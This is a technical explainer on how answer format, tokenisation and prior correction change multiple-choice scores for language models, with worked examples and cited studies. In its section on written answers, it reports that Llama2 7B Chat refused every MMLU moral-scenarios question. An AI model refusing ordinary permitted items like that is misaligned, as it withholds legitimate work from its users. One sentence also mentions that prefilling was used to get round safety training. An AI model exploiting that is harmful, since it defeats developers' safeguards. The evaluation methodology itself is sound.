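# How answer format and prior correction change multiple-choice measures of model capability

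## What a multiple-choice score measures

In a multiple-choice test, a language model answers a series of questions by choosing from a short list of options, and its accuracy is the share of its choices that match the answer key. Developers and outside evaluators use these tests often, mostly because a program can mark them and the result is a single number. Accuracy depends on what the model has learned, but also on the layout of the question and the rule the tester uses to decide which option the model has chosen.

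A test question is usually called an *item*, and its text without the options is the *stem*. In an invented example, the stem is "Scurvy results from a lack of which nutrient?" and the options are A. Thiamine, B. Iron, C. Ascorbic acid and D. Vitamin D. C is correct, and the three wrong options are called *distractors*. A tester gives this item to one small model in four ways, and the figures for each are also invented.

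| Method | What the model receives | What the tester reads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring | Stem and lettered options | The letter with the highest probability of coming next | A (0.40, against 0.37 for C): wrong |
| String scoring | Stem only | The probability of each option's text as a continuation | "Vitamin D": wrong |
| Generated answer | Stem and lettered options | The choice that the model states in the text it writes | C: right |
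| Open-ended | Stem only | The model's own answer, which a grader marks | "Vitamin C": right, if the grader knows that this is ascorbic acid |

A large current model would get the scurvy question right all four ways, but disagreements between methods are common on questions near the limit of what a model can do. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested four models on the same items on irony, metaphor, humour and other indirect language. For one of OpenAI's older models, the method that gave the highest score varied with the kind of item among generated answers, string scoring and letter scoring. The models are old and each kind had only 20 to 40 items, so the sizes of the gaps will not carry over to current systems, but the models did not change between measurements.

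The first three rows of the table are *forced-choice*, meaning the answer has to be one of the listed options. The *open-ended format* has no list to pick from. Some tests use a *multiple-response format*, in which the model must select every correct option and no others. Someone who picks a non-empty set at random from four options has a 1 in 15 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 4 on an ordinary four-option item.

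### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single letter. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Letter scoring needs one such step: the prompt ends in "Answer:" and the tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. (Other names for it in the literature are symbol scoring, label scoring and first-token readout.)

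An option's full text usually takes several tokens, and its probability is a product. As Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, write it, for a prompt x and an option with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the small model splits "Ascorbic acid" into three tokens with probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.95, and "Vitamin D" into two with probabilities 0.60 and 0.04. The products are 0.017 and 0.024, so "Vitamin D" counts as the model's answer. Multiplying many probabilities gives tiny numbers, so testers add their logarithms instead. The *log-probabilities* here are −4.07 and −3.73, and the one closer to zero belongs to the more probable string.

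Since no probability exceeds 1, an extra token can never raise the sum of log-probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives −1.36 for "Ascorbic acid" and −1.86 for "Vitamin D", which reverses the result. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by giving all candidate answers, such as "16-bit", the same form and number of tokens, but few tests have options that allow this.

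### The option prior

In the example, the model ranks A above C, although nothing about thiamine justifies this. Part of the reason may be an *option prior*, the probability a model gives an answer letter, word or string regardless of the question. This prior comes from the letter token itself, the option's position in the list, and the option's wording.

Letters and positions can have a large effect. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew 1,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, with each letter correct for 250 of them. The model llama-30B chose A on 34.6% of the 1,000 questions and D on 15.8%. It scored 53.1% on MMLU as published, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D.

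A is also the first option, so these figures alone cannot show whether the bias is toward the letter or the position. To separate the two in gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that B might label the first option or the last, and the imbalance hardly changed. They then removed the labels and asked for the text of the option. The spread of the model's accuracy across the four positions of the correct answer fell from 5.5 points to 1.0. From this and similar runs on other models, they concluded that the letter is a main cause and that position is a weaker and more erratic one. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test and called it inconclusive because the results varied so much between models. Another common check, moving the correct answer to different positions, does not separate the two effects either,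 as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges about its own finding that some models avoid D.

A fair score doesn't require settling whether models prefer certain letters or certain positions. As long as the labels run in order from A to D, the letter A is always in the first position, so the two preferences distort the score together. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) makes the same point about tests that rotate the options through every position. The paper also shows that the problem persisted after the models of 2023. When all the correct answers were placed under one letter, the choice of letter changed accuracy by an average of 16.7 points across 41 open-weight models, on benchmarks with at least three options.

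Wording also affects the result when options are scored as strings. Holtzman and colleagues give the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with "Whirlpool bath" as the right option and "Puddle" among the distractors. A model may have the right idea but put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option. The right option then gets only part of what is left, and a more common but sillier string can beat it. A reply, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), shows that this competition cannot change the choice if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. The scurvy item is far from meeting that condition. Its gap is 0.007, and the unlisted "Vitamin C" alone takes 0.56 if the model continues "Vitamin" with "C" 93% of the time.

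So changing the scoring method replaces one prior with another. Letter scoring reduces each option to a single letter, which removes most of the effect of wording but introduces biases toward particular letters and positions. String scoring on the stem alone avoids those biases because it doesn't label or order the options, but it is fully exposed to the effect of wording.

### Two things called calibration

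*Prior correction* means estimating the option prior and removing it from the scores before picking the answer. Suppose the small model gives A an average score of 0.35 and C an average of 0.22, regardless of the text beside them. Dividing its scores on the scurvy item by these averages yields 1.14 for A and 1.68 for C, so the corrected answer is C, which is right. Much of the literature calls this calibration, as in "contextual calibration" and "batch calibration".

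*Confidence calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities, stated or computed, match how often it is right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early study, though it is now dated, as its largest model had 52 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions by probability into ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, then averaged the gap between the probability in each bin and the share that were correct. Large models were well calibrated if they saw the lettered options before answering. Without the list, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, so neither probability is a good measure of the model's confidence in the answer.

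Versions of the same models with further training on human feedback looked badly overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues mostly fixed this by raising the *temperature* to 2.5, which means dividing all the log-scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. This flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so under letter scoring no answers change and accuracy stays the same. Prior correction, by contrast, is meant to change the order. A model whose confidence is well calibrated can still lean towards A on the items it finds hard, and a model with prior correction can still be confidently wrong.

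The 2022 study also reports an option prior, though it doesn't use that term. Accuracy fell steeply when "none of the above" replaced the last option of MMLU items, and even the largest model chose it too rarely. The wording of the options therefore mattered even though the models answered with a letter.

### Chance level and the chance-corrected score

Blind guessing on items with k options succeeds one time in k. This *chance level* makes raw accuracies awkward to compare between tests, and the usual remedy is the *chance-corrected score*,

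(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where a is the accuracy. Blind guessing comes out at 0 on average and a perfect result at 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60 with four options, and (0.70 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.67 with ten, because luck has less to contribute when the list is longer.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* uses the rescaling to make scores from two-option and three-option formats comparable. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies it item by item because the number of options, k, varies. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(k − 1). This is the old "correction for guessing". Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, divides the number of wrong answers by k − 1 and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. With 70 right and 30 wrong on 100 four-option items, that gives 70 − 30/3 = 60, the same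 result as before.

The formula follows from the simple *knows-or-guesses model*, which assumes that the test-taker knows the answer to a share p of the items and picks at random among the k options on the rest. Accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the chance-corrected score. If these assumptions were true, a corrected score of 0.60 would mean that the test-taker knows 60% of the answers.

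The assumption that test-takers either know an answer or guess at random is seldom true, because they often have partial knowledge. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example, someone knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one distractor on each. Guessing among the remaining three options gives, on average, 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ points, whereas the assumption implies a score of zero. If the test-taker can rule out two distractors on every item, average accuracy rises to 50%, which the formula corrects to 0.33. Someone who knows a third of the answers outright and has no idea about the rest gets the same score, though for many purposes these are very different abilities. Misinformation has the opposite effect, since a test-taker who firmly believes a distractor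 does worse than chance.

Under letter scoring, a language model that doesn't know the answer follows its option prior rather than guessing at random, so the same prompt always gives the same letter. On a four-option test where A is correct for 40% of the questions, a model that always answers A gets 40% right and a corrected score of 0.20 without knowing any of the answers. Balancing the answer key removes this error, but carelessly written options can still give clues to the right answer, a weakness that *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) discusses at length.

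The pattern of wrong answers also can't show whether a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. An even spread across the distractors is consistent with random guessing, but *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) cautions, about student tests, that equally tempting distractors would produce the same pattern. To measure partial knowledge, a tester has to ask for it, as *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) did with 31 models on three benchmarks. One of its schemes asks the model to name every option it thinks is wrong, and gives credit for each distractor eliminated unless the model also eliminates the correct answer. This changed the ranking of the models more than rephrasing the prompt did. Penalizing wrong answers while allowing abstention left the ranking close to that of plain accuracy. Frary's algebra would lead us to expect this,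 because the penalty only stretches the scale when nobody skips an item.

The chance-corrected score is still worth reporting because it makes tests with different numbers of options roughly comparable, but it does not estimate what the model would score without the options. Frary is firm that the same is true for people, who can recognise answers they cannot produce. He sees no way to predict how much the two scores would differ except by experiment.

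### Why a few points can matter

On a leaderboard, the choice of scoring method mostly affects whether models are compared fairly. The consequences are greater when the score feeds a *threshold judgement*, a decision about whether a model has reached a level of capability that triggers safeguards or limits release. If a developer sets the threshold at 70% on a four-option test, and a model gets 68% by letter scoring but 73% from generated answers, then whether the safeguards apply depends on the scoring method.

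In exams for people, candidates near the pass mark can be misclassified even when the format causes no problems. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated five-option exams with the knows-or-guesses model and set the pass mark at true knowledge of 50%. After 300 items, candidates with true knowledge of 45% still passed 9% of the time. Classifying such a candidate correctly with 95% probability took 402 items, compared with 17 for a candidate with true knowledge of 25%. Correcting for guessing changed no results when the pass mark was converted to the corrected scale. Keeping the mark at 60% while switching from raw to corrected scores raised the knowledge needed to pass from 50% to 60%. Anyone setting a capability threshold therefore has to specify whether it refers to raw or chance-corrected accuracy, and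 for how many options.

The errors in that simulation come from luck, and a longer test shrinks them. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.6 points on 300 items and about 0.8 on 3,000. Errors that come from the format would remain, because adding items of the same kind and format would only make the estimate of the distorted score more precise. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, one model lost 8.3 points and another gained 6.0.

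## Choosing how the answer is read from the model

The kind of model limits how a tester can read its answers. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, not to follow instructions, so it may continue a question by writing another question. An *instruction-tuned model* has had further training on requests and replies, and a *reasoning model* has learned to write out its working before it answers. Some developers of closed models also withhold the log-probabilities that string scoring and letter scoring require, so the tester can use only the written reply.

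Because of that last restriction, some benchmarks score open and closed models differently. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics with three options per item, uses length-normalised string scoring for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a benchmark is partly due to the difference in method, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much. The obvious remedy is to collect generated answers from the open models too.

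### String scoring and its corrections

String scoring suits base models because it uses them for what they learned to do, which is to assign probabilities to text. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, list the usual corrections to the raw sum of log-probabilities, which favours short options. Two of them divide the sum by the option's length, in tokens or in characters. The other compares the option's probability after the question with its probability when the question is missing:

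PMI(option) = log P(option | stem) − log P(option | "Answer:")

PMI stands for *pointwise mutual information*. Holtzman and colleagues proposed this kind of score in 2021 to counter competition between different wordings of the same answer. It is a form of prior correction because its second term is the option prior of the string. An option gets a high score if the stem makes it much more probable, even if it remains improbable.

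The three rules can each pick a different option on the scurvy item. In the table, the probabilities of "Ascorbic acid" and "Vitamin D" are the invented ones from the previous section, and the other figures are also invented.

| Option | Tokens | Log-probability after the stem | Divided by tokens | Log-probability without the stem | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiamine | 2 | −5.52 | −2.76 | −14.00 | **8.48** |
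| Iron | 1 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −8.00 | 3.39 |
| Ascorbic acid | 3 | −4.07 | **−1.36** | −12.00 | 7.93 |
| Vitamin D | 2 | **−3.73** | −1.86 | −9.50 | 5.77 |

"Vitamin D" scores highest under the raw sum, "Ascorbic acid" under length normalisation and "Thiamine" under PMI. Length normalisation gives the right answer here, but for a poor reason. The second and third tokens of "Ascorbic acid" have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, so they barely lower its sum but triple the number it is divided by. PMI gives the wrong answer because "thiamine" is a rare word that almost never follows a bare "Answer:", and any question about nutrients makes it far more probable. Conversely, Wiegreffe and colleagues point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that PMI lowers the score of a common answer, one to which the model gives a high probability on many questions.

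Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, weakens the correction with a factor g between 0 and 1:

score(option) = log P(option | stem) − g × log P(option | neutral prompt)

The factor g measures how similar the model's next-token probabilities are after the stem and after a neutral prompt. One version is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the distributions are identical, the stem has added nothing, so g is 1 and every option scores zero. If they don't overlap, g is 0 and the raw scores don't change. In the table, any g between 0.14 and 0.72 gives "Ascorbic acid" the highest score.

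Kumar tested this on GPT-2 models, which are now very old. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, the largest model scored 37.2% with raw scores, 47.9% with the full correction and 49.7% with a scaled one. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, the full correction lowered the score by almost 11 points, about as much as it had raised it on CommonsenseQA, while the same scaled correction matched the raw score.

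The same experiments give reason for caution about length normalisation. On Social IQa, a three-option test about social situations, it raised overall accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%. Kumar also looked separately at items whose correct option was the shortest and items whose correct option was the longest.

| Items in Social IQa | Raw sum | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the shortest (665) | 69% right | 11% right |
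| Correct option is the longest (667) | 15% right | 78% right |

Blind guessing scores 33%. Normalisation replaced a strong bias towards short options with an even stronger bias towards long ones. The overall score barely changed because the dataset's correct options are short about as often as they are long. On a test whose correct options tend to be longer than the distractors, a common fault in question writing, normalisation would inflate the score.

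Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, reports that length normalisation frequently over-corrects in this way. The paper proposes *Bayesian accuracy*, which combines the model's scores with an explicit assumption about how probable answers of each length are to compute each option's posterior probability. This removes any effect that grows in proportion to length, and it needs no further runs of the model. Oostermeijer found less length bias with this rule than with raw or length-normalised scores, across benchmarks and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. That is a good reason to prefer the rule, but it doesn't establish that the remaining score measures knowledge. Cho et al. (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, found that other superficial features of the options also affect raw and length-normalised scores. They propose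 a score that isolates the effect of the question, and it stayed stable when they modified the options.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied PMI and length normalisation to models that take images as well as text. Both corrections raised accuracy where the correct option was shorter and lowered it where the correct option was longer, so the average gain was small or negative. Kumar found the reverse for length normalisation. A tester who uses string scoring should therefore repeat Kumar's split on the test they are using, which requires no new model runs.

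The best correction depends more on the dataset than on the model. Gu and colleagues compared the raw sum, the two length normalisations and PMI on 15 base models and ten datasets. Dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. OLMES therefore fixes one rule per dataset. For example, it divides by characters for MMLU and applies no correction for BoolQ, whose answers are yes or no. The fixed rule usually scored within about a point of the best rule for each model. Fixing it in advance also stops a tester from trying all four and reporting the highest score.

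No correction makes string scoring work for an option such as "none of the above", because the model is given only the stem and the phrase has no other options to refer to. The tester needs to remove these items or use another method.

### Letter scoring

Letter scoring lets the model compare the options but ignores every token except the letters. An instruction-tuned model may put most of its probability on starting its reply with "The" or "Sure", leaving little for the four letters.

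Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable first token was one of the answer letters. On MMLU, it was a letter for 9.5% of items with Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% with Phi-4-14B. Letter scoring still gave these models accuracies of 63.1% and 76.4%. The correct letter was often the most probable of the letters even when the model was very unlikely to begin with any of them.

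Raising the total probability a model gives to the listed options doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this total across six models and three prompt layouts. Showing lettered options and one worked example brought it close to 1 for every model. But the base models OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie were most accurate when the prompt left the options out, which was also when the total was lowest. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the total and accuracy was −0.84 for both of these models, compared with 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which was also instruction-tuned.

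Another experiment on MMLU separated the effect of the question from that of the options. Listing the options without any question raised the total from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question then raised accuracy by about 12 points but the total by only 3. The total therefore mainly shows whether the model has picked up the format. A low total is a reason to compare the letter score with the score from another method, but it doesn't by itself show that the letter score is wrong.

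PMI is poorly suited to this layout. In the same experiments, it always raised accuracy when the prompt omitted the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models, which did best when the prompt included the options. Letter scoring still leaves biases towards particular letters, which need different corrections that the next section describes.

Letter scoring has one more trap, which is easy to miss because it is invisible on the page. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, the letter D is token 35, but D with a space in front of it is token 423. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the tester can add a space to the prompt and read the plain letter, or leave the space out and read the letter with its space attached. Published work does both. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two on 15 open-weight models and found higher MMLU accuracy for all 15 when the space belonged to the letter.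 The gains ran from 0.1 to 2.5 points, with a change of leader:

| Model on MMLU | Plain letter | Letter with its space |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | **82.3%** | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | **83.2%** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |

The largest difference in the study, over 11%, came from Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, so the problem can affect large models too. The better way of reading the answer also improved confidence calibration for most of the models.

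Gu and colleagues had already chosen the letter with its space, and they also put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the same token appears in both places. When *Mind the Gap* tried a space in the list with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the two readings shrank from 2.5 points to 1.4. The difference disappeared when the labels were numbers, because the model's tokenizer always splits the space from the digit. When the model wrote out its reasoning before the letter was read, the difference fell to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

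### Why weak base models score near chance on letters

With letter scoring, a model must find the right option and express its choice through a label that has no meaning outside the list. Training on ordinary prose gives a model little practice at this second step. String scoring removes that step by using the probability of the answer's text, so anything in the training text that makes "ascorbic acid" more probable after a question about scurvy counts directly towards the score.

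*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) tracked a 13-billion-parameter model of the Llama-2 design through its training. After 210 billion tokens of text, the model's MMLU score with lettered options was still at chance, while string scoring on the same questions gave a better result. String scores rose fairly steadily during training, while letter scores moved erratically. At around 800 billion tokens, the letter score suddenly jumped above the string score and stayed there. Much of this jump probably came from the model learning to use the format, though it would have looked like a sudden gain in knowledge to someone who tracked only the letter score.

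Strong base models show the reverse order, scoring higher with letters than with strings, and the gap can be very wide. Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% with strings. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), most models also did better on MMLU with the usual lettered format, the exceptions being two early models, Llama-1-7B and Falcon-7B. Scores for the Yi and Qwen families differed by almost 20 points on average between the two formats. Part of the lead with letters may come from practice at multiple-choice questions rather than from knowledge that string scoring misses. The paper cites earlier work in which adding such questions to the training data improved MMLU scores considerably but did not help on tasks in other formats.

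Disregarding this distorts rankings. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. One leaderboard used string scoring, and Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B looked nearly equal at 59.4% and 60.2%. The Llama 3 documentation used letter scoring and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. In their own results, Gu and colleagues use strings for weaker models such as MPT-7B and letters for stronger ones such as Llama3-8B. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also mixes methods, but Gu and colleagues have a better reason to, since a weak model's letter score is a very poor measure of what it knows.

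The gap between letter and string scores depends on the test as well as the model. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found consistent differences between the two scores from task to task, for nearly all the models it covered. The tasks that favoured letters were often already multiple-choice in structure.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Instruction-tuned models can write out their answers, so researchers can check whether letter scoring selects the same letter as the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for six models, with the options in ten different orders.

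| Model on MMLU | Items where the two disagree | Accuracy from the first token | Accuracy from the written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods disagree far more often than the difference in accuracy suggests. With Mixtral, they gave different answers on one item in eleven, but their scores were only 0.4 points apart, because some disagreements swap one wrong option for another and others cancel out. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods measure the same thing. These models are from 2023, and the methods agreed more often on the larger ones, so disagreement rates for current models are likely to be lower. A tester with open weights can measure the disagreement rate on a few hundred items.

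Instructions about the format helped only partly. On a set of opinion-survey questions, telling models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for most of them, but adding a sample reply of "C" to the prompt made it worse. The first token of Llama2 70B then favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the plain instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The example had created an option prior, which OLMES guards against by balancing the correct letters across its five worked examples.

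The two methods also handle refusals differently. Llama2 7B Chat refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, so its written answers received no credit, whereas letter scoring always returns a letter. Which result is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. Users would encounter the refusals, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Anyone testing for dangerous knowledge should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

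*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions in various ways and found that written answers were also more robust to these changes than first-token answers. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token matched its text, for which the two methods were about equally robust. This suggests that the problem comes more from first tokens that don't express a choice, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C", than from letters themselves.

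### Starting the reply for the model

A tester can prevent many of these false starts by writing the beginning of the reply, which is called *prefilling*. Cappelletti and colleagues inserted "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the model's turn and read the next token. Prefilling was previously used to get round safety training. In their study, average accuracy across 14 benchmarks rose for all eight instruction-tuned models, by between 1.8 and 25.9 points.

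The prefix helped Gemma-2-9B most, raising its MMLU score from 33.9%, little better than guessing, to 72.1%. Adding an instruction to reply only with one of the listed options instead raised the score nearly as much, to 70.2%. But the same instruction lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's score from 65.1% to 58.1%, while the prefix raised it slightly to 66.0%. The prefix can also lower scores. Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, despite gaining 14.9 points on average.

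On three of the benchmarks, Cappelletti and colleagues also let the models reply freely and used other language models to identify the chosen option. Letter scoring with the prefix often matched these results and sometimes beat them. That is encouraging for a method that needs only one token, although mistakes by the models reading the free replies would also lower those scores.

Prefilling requires control over the start of the reply, which a tester has with open weights but not with every hosted model. With a reasoning model, a prefix at the very start also makes the model answer before it has done any reasoning, so any prefix belongs after the reasoning.

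### Extracting the choice from text

Using the model's generated text avoids the problems of reading its answer from the first token, but a person or program must then decide which option the text selects. Wang and colleagues annotated 2,070 replies to survey questions by hand and compared several automatic methods for identifying the selected option on some of those replies.

| Reader | Replies classified correctly |
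|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral-7B with no examples | 35% |
| Mistral-7B with four examples | 72% |
| Mistral-7B after training on 80 annotated replies | 96% |
| Mistral-7B after training on 1,000 annotated replies | 99% |

Survey replies from talkative chat models are harder to read than answers to a factual test, and a current model would probably read them much better than an untrained Mistral-7B. Still, the results for the same replies range from 35% to 99%, so a component that test reports often mention only in passing can make a large difference. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) deals with such inconsistencies. Cappelletti and colleagues cite it for the concern that free-form replies may reduce agreement with human judgement unless the output is constrained.

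Extraction errors can change whether a model is judged to be above a threshold. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 72% of items, but the extractor finds no choice in 5% of the replies and the program marks these wrong. If the failures are unrelated to correctness, the reported accuracy is 0.95 × 72% = 68.4%, below a threshold of 70%. The results should therefore include the number of unreadable replies and the number that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, which is a particular risk with long reasoning.

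If the extractor picks the wrong letter, for instance B from "B is tempting, but the answer is D", the output looks like any other answer, so only a check by hand will reveal the error, whereas a missing choice is visible in the output. If a check of 100 random replies finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 300 replies, that limit drops to about 1%.

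### Which method for which model

In 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended scoring answer strings without showing the options, plus a correction such as PMI, for base models. For instruction-tuned models, they recommended lettered options and no correction. The advice for instruction-tuned models still holds fairly well, but the advice for base models should be limited to weaker ones, because base models as strong as Llama 3 70B do much better with lettered options.

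| Model | How to read the answer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or partly trained base model | String scoring, with the correction fixed in advance for each dataset | Accuracy when the correct option is the shortest, and when it is the longest |
| Strong base model | Letter scoring after a few worked examples, reading the letter with its space | The string score on the same items |
| Instruction-tuned model with open weights | Generated answer, or letter scoring with a fixed prefix if cost matters | How often the two disagree on a sample |
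| Reasoning model | Generated answer, taken after the reasoning | Unreadable and cut-off replies |
| Closed model without log-probabilities | Generated answer | A sample of extracted choices, by hand |

A tester can decide whether a base model counts as weak by running both letter and string scoring. If the letter score is near chance and the string score is clearly above it, the string score is the one to use. Taking the higher of the two scores biases the result slightly upward, by about 0.8 points for a model that guesses on 1,000 four-option items.

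Reading the generated answer is the only method that can be used to compare all kinds of models except base models, but it doesn't always give the highest score. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' study, letter scoring did best for three of the four models and generated answers did best for the fourth. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. They warn that this variation lets researchers pick a method that suits their conclusions, even unintentionally, and suggest registering the analysis before running the test.

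## Measuring and correcting a preference for letters and positions

Letter scoring takes little compute, but a model's preference for certain letters affects the score. Counting how often the model picks each letter isn't a reliable measure of that preference, because even a perfect model would pick A more often if A were the correct answer more often. Zheng and colleagues instead compared recall, the share of items the model gets right among those whose correct answer is a given letter. The standard deviation of the recalls for A, B, C and D, which they call RStd, is zero if the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. The figure of 5.5 points for gpt-3.5-turbo in the first section was its RStd on MMLU, and prompting did little to lower it. RStd was 6.1 when the prompt asked the model to treat the shuffled options fairly, and 4.5 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

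RStd can also be misleading, because in a test's published order the items with answer A differ from those with answer B, and one group may be easier. Presenting every item in several orders avoids this problem. It also shows how often the order changes the model's answer, which counting how often the model picks each letter can't show.

### Balanced orderings and the flip rate

A set of orderings is *balanced* if every option appears equally often at every position. Rotating the options gives the smallest such set, so a four-option item needs four versions rather than all 24 possible orders.

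| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thiamine | Iron | Ascorbic acid | Vitamin D |
| 2 | Vitamin D | Thiamine | Iron | Ascorbic acid |
| 3 | Ascorbic acid | Vitamin D | Thiamine | Iron |
| 4 | Iron | Ascorbic acid | Vitamin D | Thiamine |

Ok and colleagues ran 41 open-weight models on rotated versions of 12 benchmarks and took the most probable letter as the answer each time. An item flips if the text of the model's chosen option changes between versions. The *flip rate* is the share of items that flip, and it can be computed without an answer key. A model that answers A to all four versions of the scurvy item has chosen four different nutrients, so the item flips.

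One of their examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A in every version, so it was right only in the original, where A was heat. In the others, heat got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest. Near-ties like this are typical of items that flip. If one item that flips is compared with one that doesn't, the gap between the two leading options is smaller on the flipping item about 85% of the time in the median case.

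Accuracy limits how many items can flip. Only one option is correct, so a flipping item must be wrong in at least one version. With N items and K versions of each, there are N × K × (1 − accuracy) wrong answers in total, which gives

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is the average over all the versions. A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 20% of them. At 75% accuracy or below, the cap has no effect, yet the more accurate models still flipped less in that range, with a rank correlation of −0.88. A low flip rate is not proof of accuracy, though. A model that firmly believes scurvy comes from a lack of iron will pick iron in every version.

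Rotations also miss some flips. Ok and colleagues ran eight of the models on four benchmarks with the answer options in all 24 orders, and the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the rotations alone. The models ranked almost the same on both measures, so four rotations are enough to compare models.

### One spread, two causes

A tester can measure letter bias by pooling the answers to all versions of all items, computing the share that fell on each letter, and taking the standard deviation of these shares. This score is zero if every letter gets an equal share, and it grows as the answers concentrate on a few letters. Ok and colleagues prove that with balanced orderings the score is the product of two simpler quantities.

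The proof starts from the items that don't flip. On such an item the model chooses the same option every time, and that option visits each letter once, so the item adds equally to every letter. Only flipping items can make the shares uneven. Write F for the flip rate, f(r) for the share of all answers that fall on letter r, and g(r) for the same share among the flipping items alone. Then

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r),

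and subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Each letter's deviation from an even share is F times its deviation among the flipping items. The same must hold for the standard deviations, so

spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew,

where *positional skew* is the standard deviation of g, or how unevenly the answers of the flipping items fall on the letters. The result is pure arithmetic and holds for any model, but it needs balanced orderings. With random sets of four orderings, the two sides typically differed by about a sixth.

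Two invented models show why the split is useful. Both prefer A and spread their other answers evenly over B, C and D.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Positional skew | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Spread of letter choices | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A's share of answers on flipping items | 51% | 94% |
| A's share of all answers | 35% | 35% |
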